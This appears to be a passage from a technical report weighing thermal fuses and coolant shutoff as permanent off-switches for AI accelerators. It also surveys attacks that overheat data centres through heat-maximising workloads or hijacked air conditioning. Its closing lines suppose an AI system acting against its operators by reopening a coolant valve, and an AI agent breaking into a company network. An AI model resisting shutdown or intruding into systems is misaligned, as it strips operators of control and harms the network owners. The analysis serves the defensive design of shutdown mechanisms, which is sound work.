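At these prices, the cut-out saves far more than it costs. The fuse on the board costs three times what it saves, and the fuse in the package costs 88 times what it saves. If fires were ten times as costly, the fuse on the board would be worthwhile, but the fuse in the package would be worthwhile only if no more than 2.3% of the devices tripped in each cooling failure. A much higher opening temperature could keep false trips that rare, but the fuse would then do little to protect the chip.

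A smuggler could press the reset button on a cut-out, but could also bypass a permanent fuse on the board. The permanent fuse therefore adds little security unless it is out of reach, and false trips cost the most when it is. A resettable cut-out is better for cooling faults, where nobody has a reason to tamper with it.

Designers of other permanent devices take precautions against accidents. *Bricking Proof* (Sampathkumar, 2026) discusses controllers for one-time programmable fuses, where a mistaken pulse could permanently ruin a $500 processor. The recommended controller sends a pulse only after receiving both a particular 32-bit pattern and a separate command. A second timer cuts the pulse off if it lasts too long.

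Temperature alone determines whether a thermal fuse opens. A designer could put two fuses in parallel, so both must open before the power goes off. That would keep one defective fuse from cutting the power, but in a cooling failure both would heat up together.

### Overheating accelerators on purpose

An attacker who controls the heat around a thermal fuse can make it open, even though the fuse has no command input. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021) reviews research on attacks that use heat against shared data centres. A malicious customer, or someone who has broken into other customers' servers, runs workloads that produce as much heat as possible to overload the shared cooling and overheat neighbouring machines.

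This can work partly because data centres often sell more power capacity than they could supply if every customer used it at once. A study cited in the review found that an attack through 2% of the servers could dramatically affect temperatures throughout a data centre.

An attacker can also act through the building's cooling system. *HVACKer* (2017) considers computers that have no connection to outside networks but share a building with a networked air-conditioning system. An attacker who takes over the air conditioning can send a coded message by varying the temperature, which malicious software already on the computers reads through their internal sensors. The paper is mainly about sending commands this way, but it mentions that an attacker could also disrupt normal work. Disconnecting an accelerator from the internet therefore doesn't protect it from deliberate overheating if its cooling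 system is still on a network.

With today's protection, a successful attack of this kind would usually cause an outage like those at Google and AWS. With permanent fuses, it could cause lasting losses. At the prices in the example, replacing a fuse on all 10,000 boards would cost about $15 million, including lost earnings. If the fuses were inside the packages, the owner would lose accelerators worth $400 million.

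To cause such losses, an attacker would have to defeat the throttling and shutdown layers, unless the fuses opened at a lower temperature, before those layers acted. If the layers had failed and the fuses were rated for 140 °C or more, the heat would probably ruin most of the chips anyway, so the fuses would add little to the damage. The fuses would give an attacker a new way to destroy a fleet only if they opened at low temperatures.

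### Stopping the coolant as an off-switch

An authority could use the same method legitimately, by closing a valve in a data centre's coolant supply and letting heat disable the accelerators. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's review works this way. The analysis below is inferred from how existing hardware behaves, not taken from a published proposal.

The active layers would respond first. In the earlier example, a liquid-cooled accelerator drawing 1,000 W warms by about 0.7 °C per second when its cooling stops. If it starts at 85 °C and shuts down at 105 °C, it runs for about 30 seconds at full power, or perhaps a minute or two if it throttles as it warms. Shutting down nearly stops the heating, so a 140 °C fuse never opens.

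The delay could be much longer if the valve were far from the servers, because the water and air between them would absorb heat. Google's hall took about two hours to reach 44 °C.

Stopping the coolant would turn the accelerators off even without a fuse, but they could restart when the coolant returned. A fuse could make the shutdown permanent only if it opened before the active layers acted, and then an accidental cooling failure would also destroy accelerators. A fuse that opened at a higher temperature would matter only if the operator had disabled the active layers to keep computing, and the chips would probably have failed by the time it opened.

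An operator who controls the building could also reopen the valve or bring in other cooling. CyrusOne restored cooling in Aurora with additional equipment, so temporary cooling is a realistic option for an operator determined to finish a forbidden training run. To act against smugglers, the authority would first have to find the building.

Cutting the electricity is usually simpler and faster than stopping the coolant, and it doesn't overheat other equipment in the hall. In Google's incident, the heat made four storage nodes fail temporarily, and 20 customers lost access to their private clouds. Stopping the coolant could still be a useful second method where batteries and generators keep the power on, since CME's outage lasted more than ten hours even though the site never lost electricity.

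If the valve is meant to stop an AI system that is acting against its operators, it should be hand-operated so that the system can't reopen it. The shutdown might still come too late, since the AI agent in the earlier example needed only 100 seconds of one server's output to break into a company's network.
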